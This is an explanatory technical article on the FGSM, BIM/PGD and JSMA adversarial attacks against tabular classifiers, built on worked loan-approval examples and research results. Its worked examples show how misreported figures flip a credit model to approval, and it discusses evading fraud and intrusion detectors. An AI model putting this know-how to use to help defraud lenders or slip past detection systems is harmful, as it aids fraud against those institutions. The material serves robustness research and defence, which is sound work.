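# FGSM, BIM and JSMA on tabular classifiers: how the three attacks work, how they differ and what they assume

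## Rows, classifiers and what an attacker may know

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) change an input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An input altered on purpose to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. FGSM changes every input value in one step, BIM does the same in many smaller steps, and JSMA makes large changes to a few values. Researchers first demonstrated all three on images, where each input value is the brightness of a pixel.

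Banks, payment companies and network operators also run classifiers on tables. A tabular classifier takes one row, such as a loan application or the record of a network connection, and assigns it a class. The people whose data is classified often have a reason to want the wrong class. Loan applicants supply some of their own data, and *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tests how models perform when applicants alter those answers to get a loan. The European Union's AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, so lenders also have a regulatory reason to care about such manipulation. Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), but that total includes all card fraud, and the share involving adversarial examples isn't given. In intrusion detection, which sorts network traffic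 into harmless and malicious, the more serious error is to classify malicious traffic as harmless. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) studies that case and cautions that a row of altered traffic statistics may not match any traffic a person could send.

Real fraudsters may not compute gradients. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes researchers who examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had mostly used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. Research on FGSM, BIM and JSMA is better evidence of how fragile a model is than of what criminals do today.

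### How a row becomes numbers

All three attacks work on a list of numbers, so the row needs converting first. For numeric columns a common conversion is min-max scaling, which sends the smallest value in the column to 0 and the largest to 1:

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

In the Lending Club loan records that Niewzwaag and colleagues use, loans run from $500 to $40,000, so the median loan of $12,000 becomes 11,500 / 39,500, or about 0.29. Extreme values can badly distort the scale. The largest annual income there is about $8.7 million, which would put the median income of $64,000 at 0.007, so it helps to filter out implausible values before scaling. Other studies, including *FraudBench*, instead standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a change of 1 means one standard deviation.

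One-hot encoding replaces a categorical column with several 0/1 inputs, exactly one of which is 1. A home-ownership column with the values rent, mortgage and own becomes three inputs, and a renter gets (1, 0, 0). *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways to make these inputs invalid: a value other than 0 or 1, more than one active category, or no active category. Some categories have a natural order and can be encoded as a single number instead. Niewzwaag and colleagues number Lending Club's loan sub-grades from 1 (A1) to 35 (G5).

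A column is something a person fills in or a database stores, and an input is one of the numbers that reach the model. One-hot encoding turns a categorical column into a block of inputs, so a model can have many more inputs than the table has columns. In *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), the Adult census dataset has 14 columns, 6 numeric and 8 categorical, which become 105 inputs. The Lending Club version in *FraudBench* grows from 63 columns to 188 inputs.

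### From inputs to a class and a loss

A small loan model is enough to show how the rest works. It has four numeric columns, already scaled to the range 0 to 1, and it computes an approval score z as a weighted sum:

z = 3·income − 4·debt ratio + 1·years in job − 2·late payments + 0.8

One applicant has these values:

| Column | Scaled value | Weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | +3 | +1.20 |
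| Debt ratio | 0.60 | −4 | −2.40 |
| Years in job | 0.20 | +1 | +0.20 |
| Late payments | 0.30 | −2 | −0.60 |
| Constant | | | +0.80 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.80** |

The model converts the score z into an approval probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The result is 0.31, which leaves a refusal probability of 0.69, so the model refuses. Suppose this applicant would not repay. Then refusal is correct, and an attack succeeds if it pushes z above 0.

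This is logistic regression, about the simplest classifier in use. A neural network puts layers of calculation between the inputs and the score. With more than two classes, the network produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Carlini and Wagner (2016) give the standard description in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*: a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability.

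The loss measures how badly the model did on a row whose correct class is known. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. For the applicant, it is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the model had approved the applicant with probability 0.90, the correct class would have had a probability of 0.10 and the loss would have been 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. FGSM and BIM keep the weights fixed and adjust the row, usually to raise the loss.

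### The input gradient and the Jacobian

An attacker needs derivatives to find out which way to adjust the row. The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input, with the model held fixed. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the class outputs with respect to each input, with one row per class. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which introduced JSMA, calls this matrix the forward derivative.

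For the loan applicant, the gradient of the loss is 0.31 times the weights, and the approval row of the Jacobian is 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21, times the weights.

| Derivative of | Income | Debt ratio | Years in job | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (input gradient) | +0.93 | −1.24 | +0.31 | −0.62 |
| Approval probability (Jacobian) | +0.64 | −0.86 | +0.21 | −0.43 |
| Refusal probability (Jacobian) | −0.64 | +0.86 | −0.21 | +0.43 |

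The first entry means that raising scaled income by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.0093. The signs in the first two lines agree because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, which makes the input gradient equal to the refusal row divided by −0.69. With two classes, the Jacobian therefore contains no information that the gradient doesn't.

This changes if there is a third class, such as referral to a human underwriter. The gradient of the same loss would still show which changes make refusal less likely, but it would not distinguish changes that lead to approval from those that lead to referral. The Jacobian would, because it has a separate row for each. An attacker using a gradient can get similar guidance by computing the loss for the class they want and lowering it.

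A derivative describes only the effect of small changes to the current row. Papernot and colleagues show how much this matters with a tiny network that takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and is trained to output 1 only when both round to 1. For the input (1, 0.37) the network outputs 0.11, which is right. For (1, 0.43) it outputs 0.95, which is wrong, since 0.43 still rounds to 0. The derivative with respect to the second input is very large between those two points. It is small where either input is close to 0, so an attacker starting there would have a harder time.

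### What makes a row adversarial

The usual formal definition of an adversarial example comes from work on images. A changed input x′ is adversarial if it lies within a chosen distance of the original x and the classifier assigns it a class other than the true class of x. This works for images because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat.

The definition needs two changes for tables. First, the changed row must be possible, since many lists of numbers are not possible rows. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019), an early general paper on the subject, therefore requires the row to belong to a set of valid rows, in which, for instance, nobody has a negative age. Second, the change must not alter the correct answer. If the applicant actually pays off half their debt, the model may approve them, and it may be right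 to. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a change from "employed" to "unemployed", which is one edit to the table but describes a riskier borrower. The loan example is adversarial only if we assume that the applicant misreports the figures while their real finances, and so the correct answer, stay the same. The loan scenario in Ballet and colleagues' paper likewise involves a customer who files false information.

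An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, and a targeted attack aims for one that the attacker picked in advance. In a model that sorts borrowers into low, medium and high risk, an untargeted attack on a low-risk borrower succeeds if the model predicts either of the other classes. A high-risk borrower who wants a cheap loan needs a targeted attack, because only the low-risk class will do. With two classes the distinction disappears, since there is only one wrong class.

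"Within a chosen distance" can mean several things, and the choice shapes the attack. Carlini and Wagner define the three common measures:

- L0 distance is the number of inputs that changed.
- L2 distance is the straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ distance is the largest change to any single input.

Suppose the applicant changes only income and debt ratio, reporting (0.70, 0.20) instead of (0.40, 0.60). The changes are 0.30 and 0.40, so the L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance is 0.50 and the L∞ distance is 0.40. If they instead leave income alone and report a debt ratio of 0.10, the L0 distance falls to 1, the L2 distance is still 0.50 and the L∞ distance rises to 0.50. Both false reports get the loan, with z at 1.7 for the first and 1.2 for the second. An attacker using FGSM or BIM, which limit L∞, would favour the first report, while one using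 JSMA, which limits L0, would favour the second.

These numbers depend on how the row was converted. With min-max scaling, an L∞ limit of 0.01 allows each input to move by 1% of its range, which is how *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes its smallest setting. With standardised inputs, the same limit allows a move of a hundredth of a standard deviation. Switching a category from rent to own is one edit to the table, but Silva and colleagues count two changes, because one encoded input goes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Measured on the encoded inputs, that edit has an L0 distance of 2 and an L∞ distance of 1, the largest possible on a 0-to-1 scale.

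None of the three measures reflects how suspicious a change would look to a loan officer, who will check a stated income more carefully than a minor detail. Ballet and colleagues therefore give more weight to changes in the columns that an expert would probably check.

### What the attacker knows

The derivatives in the loan example were easy to compute because the weights were known. An applicant would not normally know the weights. Papernot and colleagues distinguish five levels of attacker knowledge, ordered roughly from strongest to weakest.

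| Level | What the attacker has | In the loan example | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | The model with its parameters, the data and the training method | An employee who copies the whole project | White-box |
| Architecture | The model's structure and parameters | An employee who copies only the finished model | White-box |
| Training data | Similar data, but no knowledge of the model | A rival lender with its own loan records | Grey-box |
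| Oracle | The ability to submit rows and read the outputs | An applicant who keeps refilling an online quote form | Black-box |
| Samples | Past rows and their outputs, with no choice of rows | Someone who collects other people's applications and results | Black-box |

JSMA, as Papernot and colleagues present it, needs the second level of access but not the training data. FGSM and BIM need the same access, plus the correct label or a target label to compute the loss.

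Definitions of white-box and grey-box attacks vary. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data as well as the model and its parameters, and a grey-box attacker may have the model and parameters but no data. By that standard JSMA is a grey-box attack, though Dyrmishi and colleagues list its tabular variants as white-box. In practice, these attacks depend on computing exact derivatives, which requires the model's structure and parameters, so "white-box" is most useful as a name for access to both.

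Oracle access is also stronger when the system returns scores than when it returns only decisions. If the applicant lowers the reported debt ratio from 0.60 to 0.55, z rises from −0.8 to −0.6 and the approval probability from 0.31 to 0.35. An attacker who can read the probability learns that the change helped, but one who sees only the decision cannot tell, because it stays "refused" until z passes 0. Papernot and colleagues add that the system's owner may cap the number of tries. Attackers without the parameters can still use FGSM, BIM or JSMA by building their own model and attacking that first.

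It also matters whether the attacker knows how a row is converted into the classifier's inputs. NIST singles out finance, healthcare and cybersecurity as fields where the attacker's knowledge of the feature representation is an important assumption. The applicant knows their salary in dollars, but may not know that the bank's software converts it to 0.40 or combines two answers into a debt ratio.

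Researchers who assume white-box access defend it as a worst case, because a model that survives an attacker with full knowledge should also survive one with less. He et al. give this reason for testing only white-box attacks. The argument depends on the attack being strong. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack can only put an upper bound on a model's robustness, and that the bound is of little use if the attack often fails where a better one would succeed. FGSM takes a single step, so a model that withstands it may still be fooled by a more thorough attack.

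Dyrmishi and colleagues carried out the first systematic review of attacks on tabular models, based on a search in early 2025. They found 53 studies proposing 61 attacks: 32 black-box, 23 white-box and 6 grey-box. Black-box attacks are probably the majority because researchers believe attackers seldom get access to a model's parameters. The review left out studies that only reran existing attacks, so the counts show which attacks were proposed, not which were used most. Of the studies, 24 address tabular data in general, 19 cybersecurity, 5 finance and 5 other areas. Of the 61 attacks, 38 are untargeted only, but most of the work deals with two classes, where this limitation matters less. Of the 19 attacks that rely only on gradients, 13 adapt older image attacks such as BIM and JSMA.

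## The fast gradient sign method: one step that moves every column

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Researchers already knew that tiny changes could fool image classifiers, but finding those changes took a computationally intensive optimisation. FGSM uses one gradient calculation. The attacker finds the direction in which each input feature should move to raise the loss, then moves every feature by the same amount, ε.

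### Deriving the step

The attacker wants to raise the loss J as far as possible without changing any input by more than ε. That problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so FGSM replaces the loss with its linear approximation at the current row. Let g₁, …, gₙ be the entries of the input gradient and δ₁, …, δₙ the changes to the n inputs. Then

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

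Each change appears in only one term, and the L∞ limit applies to each input separately, so the attacker can choose the changes one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice for δᵢ is +ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. If gᵢ is zero, the approximation gives no reason to move that input, and FGSM leaves it alone. The sign function returns +1, −1 or 0 in these three cases, which gives the formula

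x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where ∇ₓJ is the input gradient and y is the correct class. The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁.

FGSM uses the sign function because of the L∞ limit. Only the largest change counts towards that limit, so once one input has moved by ε, the others can also move by ε without exceeding it, and moving them less would give up some of the increase in loss. Under an L2 limit, the best step follows the gradient itself, so inputs with larger derivatives move further, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explain in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Some software also offers the L2 version, often under the name "fast gradient method", which is easy to confuse with FGSM. The FGSM formula in the *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*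 (2018) omits the sign function, so anyone who copied it would get a different attack.

Backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients during training, works back from the loss through the layers and gives the derivative for every input in a single pass. Without it, an attacker could change each input slightly in turn and measure the loss, but this would take 105 extra runs of the model for the 105 inputs of the encoded Adult dataset.

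Inputs near the edge of their range can't always move by the full ε. If the scaled value for late payments is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, a downward step gives −0.05, which is below the minimum of 0. Attack software can clip such values back into the allowed range, so this one would become 0.

### The loan applicant

For the loan applicant, FGSM with ε = 0.1 produces this row:

| Column | Before | After | Change in z |
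|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| Debt ratio | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| Years in job | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Late payments | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| **Total** | | | **+1.00** |

The score rises from −0.8 to +0.2, the approval probability rises from 0.31 to 0.55, and the model approves the loan.

The total is 0.1 × (3 + 4 + 1 + 2), where the sum in brackets is ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, here 10. In any logistic regression, FGSM shifts the score by exactly ε‖w‖₁ unless clipping reduces the change, and no other change within the limit shifts it further. The loss is still curved, so it rises by 0.43 rather than the 0.31 that the linear approximation predicts. But when refusal is the correct class, the loss always rises with z, so the row with the highest z also has the highest loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for this kind of model and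 gives the most damaging row within the limit.

The attack therefore works whenever ε is greater than |z| / ‖w‖₁. For this applicant, that threshold is 0.8 / 10 = 0.08. The false reports in the previous section altered only one or two columns, but they moved a column by 0.40 or 0.50.

FGSM also changes columns it doesn't need to change. Without the change to years in job, z would still reach +0.1 and the applicant would still get the loan. FGSM doesn't account for this because an L∞ limit doesn't restrict how many columns change.

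### Picking a class and an ε

To aim for a particular class, the attacker computes the loss for that class and steps downhill:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_target))

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, suggest targeting either a random class or the class with the lowest predicted probability. In the two-class loan example, this gives the same step as the untargeted form.

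The untargeted form needs a label, and the model's own prediction may be a better choice than the true class. Kurakin and colleagues found that an image classifier trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images. They think the step is so simple and predictable that the model learned to predict the true class from it. They call this effect label leaking, and it disappeared when they built the examples without the true label. When the model classifies a row correctly, its prediction is the true class, so both choices give the same step.

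The attacker must also choose ε, and a common variant searches for the smallest value that works. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a library of attacks in which this search tries one step size, then twice that, then three times, and stops when the class changes or ε reaches a maximum. With steps of 0.03, the loan applicant would still fail at 0.03 and 0.06 and succeed at 0.09. *Foolbox* (2017) describes another library that searches for the smallest successful step, so its users need not set ε. All the rows that such a search tries lie in the same direction from the original, so it needs only one gradient.

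### The results from 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM mainly on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier (logistic regression extended to many classes) misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images. A maxout network, a neural network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The error rate of a logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

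A quarter of the brightness range is a large change, but "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justifies it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits. On a larger network that classifies photographs, the paper uses ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. It argues that a classifier shouldn't respond to differences too fine for the camera or the file to record.

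They also trained maxout networks on random noise of the same size, but this hardly helped. FGSM still caused errors on 86.2% of images when the network was trained with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Some random changes raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel, while FGSM's changes all push it the same way.

### What the number of inputs has to do with it

The original argument about dimension relies on these contributions adding up. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average size m, FGSM shifts the score by ε·m·n. In the loan example, the shift is 0.1 × 2.5 × 4 = 1. With ε and m fixed, the shift grows in proportion to n, so a tiny ε can change the class if there are enough inputs.

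If the weights have the same average size, an image with 784 pixels gives the attacker 71 times as much effect for the same ε as a table with 11 numeric columns. An effect that requires a change of 1/255, or 0.004, per pixel would require a change of 0.28 per column in the table. That is more than a quarter of each column's range, and people would probably notice if every figure on a form changed by that much.

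That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because weights tend to be smaller when there are more of them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that standard methods set a network's initial weights to a typical size of 1/√n, which makes the total effect grow with √n instead of n. They proved this for untrained networks with many common architectures. They also trained networks on small photographs enlarged from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side, and found about the same growth. If the effect grows with √n, it is 8.4 times as large for the image as for the table, and 0.004 per pixel corresponds to 0.033 per column.

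Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, doubt that dimension matters even that much. They argue that the score of the unaltered image also grows with the number of pixels, so the relative effect of the attack stays constant. They enlarged MNIST images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. At both sizes, they needed a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel to fool the classifier on 99% of the test images.

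These results are compatible if the weights shrank at different rates. A support vector machine is trained to keep its weights small, so when an enlarged image repeats the same information in 50 times as many pixels, training can make each weight about 50 times smaller, which leaves m·n unchanged. The vulnerability of the networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained also stopped depending on image size when the penalty on large gradients was strong enough.

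So even a table with few columns can be vulnerable to small changes. The loan model has only four inputs, but its weights are large and the applicant is close to the boundary, so an ε of 0.08 is enough to change the decision. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states more generally that small changes can work against a linear classifier when the score is small compared with the overall size of the weights. Having fewer columns does reduce the advantage of a calculated attack over random errors. If all n weights have the same size, FGSM shifts the score about √n times as far as random changes of ±ε typically do, which is 28 times for 784 pixels and 3.3 times for 11 columns.

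### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because neural networks are too linear, whereas earlier guesses had blamed extreme non-linearity. In their account, designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easy to train. They reasoned that if an easily computed step derived from a linear approximation fools a network, the approximation must be fairly good.

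This has some mathematical support. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step is enough for most two-layer networks with random weights, because they are close to linear over large regions. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers networks with more layers. Both results are for random weights rather than trained ones, but *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves a similar near-linearity for a trained two-layer network in a simplified setting.

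Measurements on trained networks give less support to the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, or exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) found a way to list every region that a straight line passes through. They compared the line from an image to its FGSM version with lines in random directions. For normally trained networks in one comparison, the FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance, at the median. The extra regions would matter little if neighbouring regions had nearly the same slope, but the gradients along the FGSM line differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average.

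The step may work despite large changes in slope because the gradient predicts the direction in which the model's score will move better than it predicts the distance. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, November 2026) studied a method for detecting unfamiliar images that takes one gradient-sign step of about a third of a grey level, where an 8-bit image has 256 levels. On four image classifiers, the score moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images. The typical movement was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size, even though the step was smaller than most FGSM attacks use.

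The gradient's direction at the starting point can also become a poor guide over a larger step. In a linear model, raising ε can only help the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues tested the one-step attack aimed at the least likely class on a standard ImageNet classifier, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell to 30.8% with ε at 2 grey levels and 27.2% at 8, but was back up to 29.5% at 16. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Espindola, Santin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on tabular data. When FGSM could change all the columns in the input to a neural network that detects malicious traffic, it succeeded less often once ε passed 0.05. Every altered row allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.1, so FGSM was missing rows that would still have fooled the classifier. This is the main reason to take repeated smaller steps instead.

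Networks trained to resist attacks are also more linear than ordinary ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines, and *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that robust training cut a measure of local non-linearity by a factor of about 100. Steepness therefore seems to explain vulnerability better than linearity does. The loss of an almost perfectly linear model rises by roughly ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁, so the model can still be hard to attack if its slope is shallow. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the gradient predicted their networks' vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever training method they used.

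Linearity does not always produce adversarial examples either. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of images in which the left half was random noise and the right half was either all black or all white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise. To push a black image across the boundary, they had to turn its right half grey and then white, and by then the image belonged to the other class. In their view, adversarial examples arise when the boundary lies close to the data along a direction in which the data barely varies. A table could easily have such a direction. Suppose it lists both monthly and annual income. A model could give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative weight with hardly any effect on real rows, because the two incomes rise and fall together. FGSM would raise one and lower the other, which would change the score sharply.

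The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one made in 2014. The gradient usually gives the right direction for a small step, and steep models are easier to fool than shallow ones. The evidence doesn't support the idea that networks are close to linear over a whole typical FGSM step, or that linearity alone explains adversarial examples. Researchers still don't agree on an explanation. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that much of the problem comes from networks packing more concepts into their internal representations than they have room to keep apart. Nearly all of this work is on images.

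### What FGSM assumes

FGSM needs a model with a nonzero gradient with respect to its input. A decision tree's output is constant except for jumps at its split thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The sign function then returns 0, and the attack leaves the row unchanged. The attacker also needs the model's parameters, or a substitute model, to compute the gradient.

A label is easier to get. A loan applicant doesn't have to know whether the bank would be right to refuse the loan, because they can use the targeted form with "approved" as the target.

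A single ε is harder to justify for the columns of a table than for the pixels of an image. Pixels all share one brightness scale, and the precision of the image file gives a natural size for a negligible change. In the loan example, ε = 0.1 treats a tenth of the range of incomes as equal to a tenth of the range of late payments, but the two changes need not be equally easy to fake.

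## The basic iterative method: many small steps inside the same limit

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original row, and uses it for the whole move. BIM takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new row and repeats, keeping every input within ε of its original value. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. Some papers call it iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM.

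### One iteration

The attack starts from the unaltered row, x₀ = x, and repeats this update, where α is the size of one step:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Each iteration runs in this order:

1. Run the model on the current row and compute the loss for the label y, which stays the same throughout.
2. Backpropagate to get the input gradient at the current row.
3. Add α to each input with a positive derivative and subtract α from each input with a negative one.
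4. If an input is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the edge of that limit.
5. If an input is outside its permitted range, move it back to the nearest end of the range.

The last two operations make up the clip. With min-max scaling, they keep input i between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(1, xᵢ + ε). With ε = 0.1, an input that starts at 0.05 can move between 0 and 0.15. Standardised inputs don't range from 0 to 1, so the attacker needs each column's minimum and maximum. The clip is a projection, meaning it returns the closest point that satisfies both limits, as Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*.

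As with FGSM, a targeted attack uses the loss for the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. A ten-step attack computes ten gradients, while FGSM computes one.

### The original settings

Kurakin and colleagues worked with pixels stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. They set α to 1, so each step changed a pixel by one grey level, and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. That is 5 steps for ε = 4, 20 for ε = 16 and 36 for ε = 32. They chose the formula heuristically, to let the image reach the edge of the ε limit while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

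Neither the step size nor the number of steps has a direct counterpart in a table. A grey level is the same for every pixel, but table columns have no common smallest change. In the Lending Club data, one dollar of loan is about 0.000025 of the column's range, while one loan sub-grade is about 0.029. The formula for the number of steps also assumes that ε is measured in grey levels. With ε = 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, it gives an eighth of a step. Replacing ε with ε/α in the formula fixes the units, but the attacker still has to choose α.

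### When iteration changes nothing

On the loan model, five BIM steps of 0.02 end at the same row as FGSM with ε = 0.1. The input gradient is the approval probability times the weights, so the derivatives grow as the probability rises during the attack, but their signs never change. Each step therefore moves every column in the same direction as before and adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 to the score, which goes from −0.8 to −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0 and finally +0.2.

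*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) shows the same thing in a test of logistic regression. It compares FGSM with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is BIM started from a random point within the ε limit. Performance is measured by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. The AUC falls from 0.904 to 0.758 across four attack strengths, and at each strength the two attacks give the same AUC to four decimal places.

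Neural networks can behave this way too if ε is small. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) report that the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD.

### When iteration matters

Iteration helps when the effect of one column depends on the value of another. Let u and v be the changes to an applicant's scaled income and number of credit cards, and suppose the model approves the loan when this score is above 0:

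g(u, v) = −0.3 + 2u − 0.5v + 15uv

Extra cards count slightly against the applicant at their current income but in their favour at a higher income. The derivatives are 2 + 15v for income and −0.5 + 15u for cards, so at the starting row they are 2 and −0.5.

FGSM with ε = 0.2 therefore raises income and lowers the number of cards, which gives (0.2, −0.2). The linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.5, but the product term subtracts 0.6, so the score ends at −0.4, lower than it started. A different ε wouldn't help, because the score never rises above −0.20 anywhere along FGSM's line.

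BIM with α = 0.05 takes the same first step and then corrects it:

| Steps taken | u | v | Derivative for v | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.25 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | +1.00 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | +1.75 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | +2.50 | +0.35 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | +2.50 | +0.48 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | +2.50 | +0.60 |

After one step, income is high enough for extra cards to help, so v stops falling and starts to rise. The model approves the loan from the third step on. Income reaches its limit at the fourth step, and clipping keeps it there while v continues to rise.

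### How many steps are enough

Four steps of 0.05 add up to exactly ε, but after four steps v has only reached 0.10. It is 0.10 short because one step moved it down by 0.05 instead of up by 0.05. In general, an input that moves the wrong way for k steps and the right way from then on needs ε/α + 2k steps to reach the edge of the limit, which here is 4 + 2 = 6.

If the number of steps times α equals ε, BIM reaches a corner of the allowed box, where every input has changed by the full ε, only if no gradient sign changes between steps. Setting α this way is common. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) offers α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps, as an alternative to clipping, since T steps of that size can't exceed the limit. The sample code in *Torchattacks* (2020), a paper on a software library, uses four steps of 1/255 for an ε of 4/255. He and colleagues use ten steps of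 ε/10 on tables. The attack can still succeed with such settings, as it does after four steps in the example, but any input that changes direction ends up less than ε from its original value.

Steps that add up to less than ε are a bigger problem. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small neural network on two tables of security data and found that PGD did less damage than FGSM. Averaged over values of ε from 0 to 0.30, the network's accuracy on phishing URLs was 61.0% under FGSM and 72.5% under PGD. They trace this to the step size. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move an input by at most 0.1 from its starting point, but six of the nine nonzero values of ε were larger than that. With larger steps, PGD no longer did less damage than FGSM.

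Other researchers use steps that add up to more than ε. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for ε = 0.3, and up to 20 steps of 2 grey levels for ε = 8. The most severe BIM attack in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, takes 500 steps of 1.2 grey levels for ε = 8, which add up to 75 times ε.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. It also warns that an iterative attack that does worse than a single-step one is often faulty. A tie isn't always a sign of a fault, because the two attacks should tie on logistic regression.

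### BIM and PGD

BIM starts from the original row and PGD from a random point within the ε limit. Otherwise they are nearly the same, and the library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* implements BIM as PGD with the random start switched off. Not everyone uses the names this way, so an attack labelled PGD may not have a random start.

A random start can move an input away from the edge it needs to reach, leaving it up to 2ε from that edge. PGD can therefore need twice as many steps as BIM, even on a linear model. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses 40 steps of 2ε/40, which is just enough to cross the whole allowed range.

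The starting point can also determine where the attack ends. In the credit card example, suppose PGD starts at (−0.10, −0.15). Both derivatives are negative there, so both inputs fall until they reach (−0.2, −0.2), where the score is exactly 0 and the loan is still refused. No single step from there improves the score, although (0.2, 0.2) would give 0.6. BIM started from a better point in this example, but it could get stuck on another row. This is why attackers run PGD from several random starts and keep the best result. On a network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist PGD, accuracy on handwritten digits was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps per image and 90.4% with 20 random starts.

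They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images per dataset. The final losses were very similar, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) later tested PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's movement. Runs of 1,000 steps tended to level off at suboptimal losses whichever fixed step size they used, but a version that adjusted its own step size reached higher losses.

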